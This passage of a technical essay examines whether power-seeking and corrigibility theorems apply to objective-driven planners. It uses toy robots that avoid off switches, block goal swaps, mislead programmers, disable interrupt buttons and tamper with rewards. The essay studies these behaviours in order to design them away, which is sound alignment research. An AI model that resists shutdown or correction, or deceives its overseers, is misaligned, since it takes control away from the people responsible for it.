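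The cautious rule can block every option. At the dam, "no harm to people downstream" might cover only floods, or it might also cover farmers who lose their crops when the reservoir runs dry. If fully opening the gate has a 1 in 50 chance of causing crop losses, the rule blocks it, even though the stricter yearly limit had already ruled out every other setting. LawZero's code can always return no prediction, but the dam's controller has no equivalent option, because leaving the gate where it is also has consequences.

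Specifying harm is still easier than writing a full cost function, because a veto only has to detect outcomes bad enough to forbid, while a cost function has to rank all the outcomes a planner might compare. The veto can err toward refusing where refusing loses little. The Predictor also accepts ordinary language, so designers could ask about "serious injury" without defining it in terms of latent states. Dalrymple and colleagues give up that convenience to get proofs, because a verifier needs a formal specification.

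The proof also depends on the world model. If extreme storms at the dam become 20 times as common as in the model, the half-open gate breaks the daily limit even though the verifier made no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models, and designers could use the worst bound among them. This helps only if at least one model is pessimistic enough. LawZero's guarantee has the same weakness. It compares the Predictor with the best estimate that the data and prior assumptions support, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor can miss it.

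*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model that covers every effect of the AI system relevant to the specification, though the model need not be complete. Engineers can come fairly close to building such a model for a dam. For an agent that negotiates contracts or advises a government, the model would have to predict how people react to what the agent tells them, in terms formal enough for a verifier to use.

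## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover planners with a limited horizon

Alex Turner complained that nobody in the 2019 debate had asked how often power-seeking would be an agent's best choice. To answer that question, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the opposing view, that such worries come from treating machines as if they were people. Their main result about shutdown concerns an agent that optimizes reward over an unlimited future. An objective-driven agent plans only H steps ahead and relies on its critic to estimate later costs, so it isn't obvious that the result applies.

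### What the theorems prove

The theorems describe agents in a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A policy π picks an action in every state. Its *visit distribution* from a starting state s is

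f(π, s) = Σ γᵗ × E[e(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time t and a 0 for every other state. The visit distribution therefore records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. To get the value of the policy, multiply each entry by that state's reward and add up the results. The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there.

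Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy for a given R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

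Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the expected value of that state's reward, 1/2. In a state where it can either stay or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is the expected value of the larger of the two rewards, 2/3. If it can visit the second state but must return after every visit, its POWER is between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on γ.

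These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. For example, if only the off state carries a reward, it has the most POWER. The theorems therefore use "most" in a special sense. For any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, they consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. One state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting function or distribution, at least as many reassignments favor the first state as favor the second. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half.

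If an agent can enter a hall or a closet, and the hall's options include a relabeled copy of the closet's, then the hall has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. If the agent can reach the two places only by choosing between them now, entering the hall is also optimal for most reward functions. Both results hold for every discount rate γ, but real environments rarely contain exact copies. The result about shutdown needs less symmetry, but it assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state, so it tends to avoid the off state, which it could never leave. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to show that optimal choices follow the same pattern when γ is slightly below 1.

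Acting optimally also doesn't always mean seeking POWER. In one of the paper's environments, one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second path is twice as likely to be optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. They require only that its way of choosing is *retargetable* from shutdown to survival, meaning that whenever its goal leads it to choose shutdown, swapping some of the numbers in that goal makes it choose survival. If n different swaps do this and always produce different goals, at least n times as many versions of the goal favor survival as favor shutdown. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the versions favor survival.

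The simplest case is a game of Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is worth 10 in two of them, so a player that maximizes utility survives in the other four. A player that minimizes utility also survives in four. A less demanding player picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives in the two assignments where death is worth 0, and is equally likely to survive or die in the other four.

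### Which conditions a planner meets

The requirement of near-optimal choice is the smallest obstacle to applying the theorems to planners. Turner and Tadepalli cover an agent that draws k outcomes at random and picks the best, much like a planner that tries k random action sequences. The match is imperfect because, as they put it in a footnote, randomly turning a steering wheel is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. If a robot survives only by picking the right one of two actions ten times in a row, a random sequence succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A planner that samples 100 sequences would then find a way to survive only about 9% of the time, whatever its cost function.

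Turner and Tadepalli found the same dependence on search in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, whatever the rewards are. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the rewards can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general.

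The states cause more difficulty because LeCun's agent plans in a continuous latent space and observes only part of the world. The general retargetability theorem does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

The count also includes only goals that the agent could have. It is largest when designers could give any reward to any state, but LeCun's cost is a weighted sum of a few terms, and changing the weights can't produce every assignment of costs to states. Turner and Tadepalli analyze a similar case, in which the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If a reward function makes the player stay for the key, swapping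 the values of the key and the sword makes it leave. This swap guarantees only that at least half of the reassignments favor leaving, however many rooms lie beyond. The theorems may give no stronger guarantee for a cost module with a few terms.

### A corridor with nine end rooms

An invented example shows the effect of the horizon. A robot stands at the entrance to a corridor. One action switches it off for good. The other sends it down the corridor, where it can only move forward until, on step d, it enters one of nine end rooms and stays there. The planner predicts H steps ahead and scores only the last predicted state. Each state's cost, including the off state's, is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

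If H is less than d, every plan that enters the corridor leads to the same square. The planner compares the cost of that square with the cost of being off. Each is equally likely to be lower, so the planner chooses to stay on half the time. If H is at least d, the planner compares ten states: nine end rooms and the off state. Each is equally likely to have the lowest cost, so the planner chooses to stay on nine times in ten. This matches Turner and Tadepalli's n/(n + 1), with n = 9.

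Turner and colleagues describe the short-sighted case in this example in their own setting. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, and if the rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent is equally likely to go either way.

Replanning can make a robot with a short horizon even more likely to switch off. Let d be 10 and H be 1, and suppose the operator offers the off switch again at every step. The robot must pass nine squares before the end rooms fall within its horizon, and it gets that far only if being off has a higher cost than every one of those squares, which happens one time in ten. A robot with a horizon of 10 or more would still choose to stay on nine times in ten.

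When an agent plans over a short horizon, more reward assignments can also favor death than survival in a single choice. In Turner and Tadepalli's hypothetical version of Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five available actions and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If it scores only those five actions, at least four times as many reward assignments favor one of the four fatal actions as favor the ladder.

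But a planner with a limited horizon can still tend to survive. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a player that cares only about the screen it will see at step 1,000. An exhaustive search 1,000 steps deep would find its best plan, so this player is a planner with a fixed horizon. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can collect different items and visit different rooms. The great majority of reward assignments therefore make it leave. Such a planner's tendency to survive depends on how many distinct outcomes it can reach before the horizon ends.

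### How a critic restores the long view

A critic can give the robot in the corridor the same preference for survival without a longer horizon. If the critic has trained on many episodes in which robots walked to the end and entered the room with the lowest cost, it will estimate that same cost for every square in the corridor. A planner with H = 1 that uses this estimate chooses survival nine times in ten, just as it would if its horizon reached the end rooms.

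If the robots in those episodes entered rooms at random, the critic learns the average cost of the nine rooms instead. When the costs are drawn from a uniform distribution, this average is as likely to be above the cost of being off as below it, so the planner again chooses survival half the time.

| Planner | Chance of choosing survival |
|---|---|
| H below d, no critic | 1/2 |
| H at least d, no critic | 9/10 |
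| H below d, critic trained on random choices of room | 1/2 |
| H below d, critic trained on the best choices of room | 9/10 |

Turner and colleagues make a related point in an appendix, where they calculate POWER for an agent that doesn't know the best policy. An agent that acts at random gets the average of one random reward. Once it has learned how to reach three of five end states, it gets the best of three rewards, and once it can reach all five, it gets the best of five. Similarly, a critic's estimates of what survival is worth should improve as the agent gets better at using its options.

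A longer horizon or a better critic can make the planner avoid the off switch only if the world model represents shutdown. A model trained only on recordings made while the robot was running has no data on what happens after the switch is pressed, so it might predict that the robot will carry on as before. The planner would then have no reason to avoid the switch, because the predicted outcome would be the same whether or not it was pressed.

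The result also depends on whether the agent expects costs to continue after shutdown. The planner in the corridor scores only the last state, but LeCun's planner adds up the costs of all predicted states. Suppose the robot spends 20 steps in its chosen room and the room's cost counts at every step, but the cost of being off counts only once. With costs drawn from a uniform distribution, and ignoring costs in the corridor, the robot would choose survival only about one time in five. If the cost of being off also counted at every step, it would again choose survival nine times in ten. A cost based on the cup's distance from the coaster keeps accumulating after shutdown, so a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to survive. A cost on motor force stops accumulating at shutdown, and a longer horizon can then weaken that incentive.

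This limits how far the theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies to the design. The theorem concerns goals that an agent learns. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end were goals that fit that training equally well. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

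Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training has not fixed the rewards of the new states, so swapping the rewards of the off state and some other new state turns one compatible goal into another that is equally compatible. If the agent can keep returning to n states often enough, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

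"Often enough" means that the agent's expected discounted number of visits is more than 1, so the discount rate γ acts as a horizon. If an agent needs d steps to reach a state and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.72 for d = 5, or above about 0.94 for d = 50. As γ rises, more distant states meet the threshold, and the guaranteed share of goals that favor survival grows.

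The theorem requires rewards that are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. An agent that minimizes nonnegative costs has rewards that are never positive, so the proof does not cover it. Like other arguments that count possible goals, the theorem can apply to the critic but not to the intrinsic cost. It also treats every compatible goal as equally likely, which leaves it open to Belrose and Pope's parody.

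A critic can also make an agent put off shutdown even when shutdown is its goal. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that confuses reward with value, the reward it can expect later. It gets credit for taking steps toward shutdown, and may stay on to keep collecting that credit. LeCun's original formula could have this effect because it adds the critic's estimate at every step. For example, if the designers give shutdown a one-time cost of −10, the critic estimates −10 for standing next to the switch. A robot that plans to stand there for three steps predicts a total cost of −30, which it prefers to the −10 it would get by switching off at once. If the planner adds the critic's estimate only at the end of each plan, waiting no longer lowers the predicted cost.

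### Objections to counting goals

Readers have drawn different conclusions from these theorems. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The original paper had cautioned that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) restates "most reward functions" as "almost all" and concludes that sufficiently far-sighted agents will choose confrontation with humans. Far-sightedness matters, as the corridor shows, but "almost all" also requires a very large number of options. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reads the theorems more accurately, as results about tendencies across possible objectives and "not facts about any fixed agent".

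Thorstad calls one of his three objections to the theorems premise shifting. The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that seek to disempower humanity. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. He is right. The robot in the corridor, for example, avoids the switch but takes nothing from anyone. But avoiding shutdown is itself a problem for anyone who needs to correct the agent.

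Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence". By Thorstad's account, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that disempowering people would help them do so. Disempowering people could remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes between keeping an option and maximizing the chance that it remains. For example, a robot may prefer a route with more exits without wanting to guard every exit. He concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they want.

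In an objection he calls threat durability, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. If the corridor had an 81-state Dreamland alongside its nine end rooms, a planner that could see all 90 would choose Dreamland nine times in ten. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems must either accept this easy fix or admit that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally. If they admit that, we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

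For a planner in latent space, the answer depends on the encoder. If it maps every dream state to the same latent state, they all have the same cost, and Dreamland counts as one state. Survival is then optimal nine times in ten, as before. But if the encoder also maps the nine end rooms to a single latent state, survival is optimal only half the time. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes the cost module can distinguish. Engineers can test this in a trained agent, but they can't determine it from a map of the corridor.

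Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. He thinks a reasonably trained superintelligent agent would be no more likely than he is to end up with one of the bad rearrangements.

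This objection is strongest for the intrinsic cost, because engineers can calculate what a planner would do with it without counting alternatives. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

However, people choose goals deliberately, which can also make survival more likely than the count suggests. People build robots to deliver medicine or fetch coffee, and a robot that is off can't do either. If one of the end rooms is the ward that needs the medicine, it will have a low cost and the off state a high one. A planner whose horizon reaches the ward then chooses survival every time. Random goals better describe our ignorance about the critic, or about the tasks that future users will set.

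Designers can also give an agent preferences to which the count does not apply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents can press buttons that make the game last longer, and the training rewards them for making every possible length equally likely. Within each length, they try to collect as many coins as they can. Suppose the robot in the corridor had learned this perfectly, and that shutdown at the entrance gave a short history and every end room a long one. The robot would then choose survival half the time, however many end rooms there were.

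### When convergence predicts what an agent will do

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a setting closer to a planner's. The agent faces a finite decision tree, and its utility depends only on the final outcome, as it does for a planner that scores the last predicted state. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about the goal, only that any given set of utilities is equally likely however they are assigned to the outcomes, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

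He measures power by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the branch with the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

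But Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can predict choices in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12.

| Goal | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
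|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad (0), the rest are good (1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is good (1), the rest are bad (0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the good one more likely. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which branch gives it more useful power. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so instrumental convergence often can't be used to predict them.

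The claim that power is useful for most goals predicts more about an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position serves any goal better, so nearly every agent would accept some loss or risk to gain absolute or near-absolute power. In a world where many agents hold each other in check, even the strongest can't expect to get that much power, and the losses from seeking it may outweigh the gains. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

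An objective-driven agent's relevant tree ends at step H, unless the critic extends it. Within a few seconds, a robot arm might gain nearly complete control over where a cup ends up, but not over the people in the building. If an agent plans a company's affairs ten years ahead, its tree can include far greater control, provided its world model is good enough to predict how to get it. Whether the agent would seek that control still depends on what it must give up to get it and how well it expects to do without it.

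## Whether a replaceable cost module removes the incentive to protect one's goals

An objective-driven agent keeps its cost function in a separate module, so engineers could change that function without retraining the world model. According to the classical theory, a capable agent would try to stop them. Whether an objective-driven agent would try depends mostly on what its planner predicts about the agent's later behavior.

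LeCun's statements about who may change the cost are hard to reconcile. In his 2022 paper, neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, but the configurator can set the weights of its terms. In 2019, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he said that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to add terms to the objective to prevent unforeseen bad behavior.

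At least three operations could count as changing the cost. The agent can set itself a subgoal, as when an agent traveling to Paris finds its taxi and then looks for the gate. An operator can swap the task cost, for instance to make a robot carry blue boxes instead of red ones. An operator can also change the basic cost, for instance by adding a guardrail.

Changing a subgoal causes no conflict, because the agent does it to lower a higher-level cost that stays the same. LeCun's ban on modification applies to the basic cost. If nobody can alter that cost, the agent has no reason to guard it, but correcting a mistake in it requires taking the agent out of service. The classical theory predicts a conflict when an operator changes the cost of a running agent.

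### Why a utility maximizer resists correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. The agent still has a reason to prevent the change, because it judges the change by U, just as Omohundro's chess robot judged a switch to checkers by its goal of playing chess. It also has a reason to make the programmers believe that they wanted U all along.

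Designers could add a penalty for deception, but Soares and colleagues thought this would only make the agent search for ways to mislead people without meeting the penalty's definition of deception. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They instead wanted an agent with no incentive to resist.

They tried to write a utility function for the simplest correction, a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal utility. If someone does, it gets a fixed payoff c for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing. By misleading them, at a cost of 1, the agent can lower that chance to 10%:

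Leave the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c

Mislead them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c

Misleading the designers is worthwhile for the agent if c is below 7.75. If the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90% at a cost of 1, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, doing so is worthwhile if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that any costly action of either kind becomes worthwhile if c is low enough or high enough, respectively. Setting c to exactly 10 removes both incentives here. The designers have to set c closer to 10 when manipulation costs the agent less.

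### Three ways to judge a change of goal

This argument takes for granted that the agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behavior. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treated these as separate design choices and defined three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee its changed behavior? | Attitude to changing its own goal | Main risk |
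|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either | Seeks an easier goal | Cares only about surviving to enjoy it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it make its own utility 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, and then only has to make sure nobody restores the old function. A realistic agent doesn't use it, because if it did, its future self would stop trying to win at chess.

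Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent judging by its present utility function has an optimal policy that never modifies that function. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. They added that such an agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a badly specified utility function. This last claim extends the same reasoning but is not part of the theorem, because their formal model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself.

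The hedonistic case applies to LeCun's configurator. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, so if the configurator sets every weight to zero, the cost is zero in every state. A configurator trained to lower the cost as currently weighted could learn to do that. To prevent this, engineers would have to train it against a version of the cost with fixed weights.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for goal preservation. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and it will protect its goal if that plan includes doing so.

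### A swap with five steps left

A warehouse robot might have a cost function that adds 1 for each step it isn't carrying red boxes. With five steps left in the shift, an operator is about to replace this function with one about blue boxes. The robot can block the swap by driving out of radio range while it works, which adds 2 to its cost.

In the realistic case, the planner predicts that the robot will carry blue boxes after the swap, which has a cost of 5 under the current cost function. Blocking the swap has a cost of only 2, so the robot blocks it.

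LeCun's planner, at least in its basic form, makes no such prediction. It proposes five actions, runs the world model on them and scores the results by the current cost. In the best plan, the robot carries red boxes for all five steps at a cost of 0. Blocking the operator would add 2 and gain nothing, so the robot lets the operator proceed. The predicted five steps of carrying red boxes will not happen, because the robot will discard the plan and make a new one under the new cost. The planner scores each sequence as if the robot will complete it, although in receding-horizon planning the robot rarely does.

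A planner could also score each step by the cost function that will be in force at that step, as the hedonistic agent does. It then compares how well it can do at the current task and the new one. LeCun's paper allows negative costs for pleasant states, so the new task might lower the total cost below zero.

| Planner | Predicted cost if it allows the swap | Predicted cost if it blocks | Choice |
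|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees its changed behavior, uses the old cost | 5 | 2 | Block |
| Scores a fixed action sequence by the old cost | 0 | 2 | Allow |
| Uses the cost then in force; new task costs 1 per step | 5 | 2 | Block |
| Uses the cost then in force; new task costs −1 per step | −5 | 2 | Allow |

In the last row, the robot would accept an added cost of almost 5 to make sure the swap happened. It might pester the operator or press the key itself.

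*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reached the same result for agents that plan with their current reward function. In its grid world, the designers want the agent to collect diamonds but have mistakenly rewarded it for collecting rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent meets them, and certain tiles let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward maximizer uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behavior avoids the user and collects rocks. One that plans with its current reward function but ignores this change doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, so the user corrects its rewards and it collects diamonds.

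The 2016 paper treated this kind of ignorance as a hazard, because an ignorant agent might damage its own program. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let people change it. LeCun's basic planner lets people change its objective, but it wasn't designed to. Engineers who improved its predictions of its own behavior could remove this property without noticing.

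### How a planner can come to foresee the swap

The 2019 result assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the robot has a screen that shows its current task, and the warehouse staff bring it red boxes only while the screen shows "red", so no more arrive after a swap. The world model can learn this pattern like any other fact about the warehouse, and it then predicts a cost of 5 even for a fixed sequence of actions. The robot now has a reason to block the swap even if it doesn't predict that its own goal will change.

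Shutdown has a similar effect. If the operator plans to switch the robot off for the last five steps, and the world model has learned that the motors don't respond when the power is off, every sequence of commands leads to a cost of 5. The robot therefore accepts a cost of 2 to prevent the shutdown. So planning with a fixed action sequence can make an agent accept a new task without removing its incentive to avoid the off switch.

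The planner can also foresee the swap if it uses a learned policy to predict the future. To save time, engineers might let the planner choose only the next few actions and have the amortized actor choose the rest. The configurator prepares the actor for each task, so if the latent state records which task is active, the simulated actor switches to blue boxes after the swap, and the planner counts the cost of 5.

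In a hierarchical planner, the upper level treats the lower level as part of the world it predicts. It might set the subgoal of moving all the red boxes to the loading dock and predict where they will be in an hour. If this subgoal has usually failed after an operator reset the lower level, the upper level can learn to predict that failure and plan to keep the operator away.

A critic can lead an agent to seek or avoid changes to its cost function without explicitly modeling the agent's later choices. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and uses a critic to estimate the costs after that. The critic was trained on many episodes in which an operator came to the console and swapped the cost function. If engineers rescore those episodes with the present cost function, the critic learns to predict a cost of about 5 when an operator is at the console, and the planner will accept a cost of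 2 to avoid that state. If the memory instead keeps the costs recorded at the time, the critic learns how high costs were under the new task, and the robot seeks or avoids swaps depending on whether those costs were low or high. Engineers could avoid both results by training the critic only on episodes, real or imagined, in which the cost function never changes.

The agent may also have a reason to protect its world model. Further training changes the latent space, so the same cost function can come to favor different behavior. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent that foresees this may have an incentive to keep its predictive model as it is, while an agent that ignores it has no such incentive. An immutable cost function could therefore give a foresighted agent a reason to stop learning, or at least to avoid learning that changes how it scores the world.

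### Hiding the interruption from the agent

Orseau and Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents (2016) dealt with robots that people sometimes stop during training. The agent should learn to behave as if no interruptions would occur, so that it doesn't learn to avoid them. Some reinforcement learning methods already do this. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports that Q-learning ignores interruptions, while the related method Sarsa may or may not ignore them, depending on how engineers adapt it. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Sarsa ignores interruptions when it learns from the actions the agent chose, but tries to disable the off switch when it learns from the actions after an operator has modified them.

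The choice of training data also affects a world model, but in the opposite direction. If the data pair each state with the robot's command, the model learns that commands fail when an operator intervenes, and the planner can try to prevent the intervention. If the data instead pair each state with the movement the motors made, the model learns only the effects of movements, and the planner plans as if it could always choose the movement.

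*Enter the Matrix* (2017) shows the problem in a grid world. An agent that operators interrupted during training learned to walk to the interrupt button, disable it and return to the square where it earned reward. The paper's remedy is to have the button move the agent into a simulation in which the interruption never happened. The agent keeps collecting simulated reward there while the operator moves its body. An agent with a good world model might notice afterwards that its surroundings don't match what it remembers.

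Ignoring interruptions also has a practical drawback, because the agent won't prepare for them. For example, a kitchen robot that never predicts being switched off won't put down a hot pan beforehand.

### Paying the agent not to care

Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* changes the agent's incentives without changing its foresight. When someone presses the button, the agent's utility gains a term that makes up for what it loses. In the warehouse, the designers would subtract 5 from the cost after a swap. The foresighted planner then predicts a cost of 0 if it allows the swap and 2 if it blocks the swap, so it lets the operator proceed.

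*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a simple version that compensates the agent for what it would expect to earn from the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent may still avoid the button, because the compensation leaves out what it loses by going there. If the console is so far from the red boxes that going there costs 3, the agent is compensated for the swap but still loses the 3.

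LessWrong's entry on *utility indifference* describes a flaw in another version, in which the compensation equals the best expected result under the old goal minus the best expected result under the new one. It warns, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function," because an agent can gain by making its prospects at the new task look poor when the designers calculate the compensation, and then doing well at it.

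An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires the agent to want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) notes that the designs in the 2015 paper don't ensure that an agent's creations also obey shutdown commands. The warehouse robot might send out a helper with no radio, simply because a radio costs something.

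Carey and Everitt (2023) proved in *Human Control* that indifference can work if the agent's normal behavior leaves the person watchful and able to shut down both the agent and any helpers, the agent treats every instruction as possible, and caution has no downside. For a robot that can build or hire other machines, ensuring that a person can shut down those helpers is a large part of what the designers were trying to achieve.

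### Making the agent uncertain about its objective

In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot doesn't know how much a person values its plan. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits, and the person knows the plan's value and switches the robot off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

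The robot's incentive to wait for the person's decision weakens as it becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead has an expected value of 9.8. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting has an expected value of only about 9.4, so the robot does better going ahead without asking.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game assumes an agent that already tries to maximize a person's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. LeCun's planner minimizes a cost whose formula the designers have fixed, so it has no uncertainty about its objective. Designers could instead make the agent infer the cost. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward goes to the user as soon as it can. But if it has the wrong model of how people express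 what they want, it may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Soares and colleagues similarly objected that an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction might be unsure which drug works best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. This method satisfies the 2015 requirements about the shutdown button and about pursuing the goal when the button isn't pressed. An extension addresses the requirement that new agents also obey shutdown commands.

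### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

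The theorem assumes that the agent predicts what it would choose at each later step and reasons backward from there. A planner that scores a fixed action sequence doesn't do this, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, although the warehouse robot can still reach the same result by learning that its motors stop. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. LeCun's designers could make this assumption false by adding a guardrail. If the guardrail added a penalty of 4 for blocking the operator, the cost of blocking would rise from 2 to 6, and the robot would accept both the swap and the shutdown unless it found a kind of blocking that the guardrail doesn't cover.

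In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing might be catastrophic, and an agent that respects human preferences would also mind disobeying it. The objection is reasonable for an agent with these concerns, but an objective-driven agent will act on the request only if its cost function penalizes the predicted catastrophe or the disobedience.

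Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, as Cullen and colleagues did in their grid worlds. Thorstad argues that this makes agents less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button so that it has time to collect both coins, but an agent trained as Thornley proposes presses it only about half the time. The loss has no upper limit, because designers can add more coins to the longer game. The proposal also doesn't stop the warehouse robot from protecting its goals, since the shift lasts five steps whether or not the robot blocks the swap.

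### What the shutdown experiments cover

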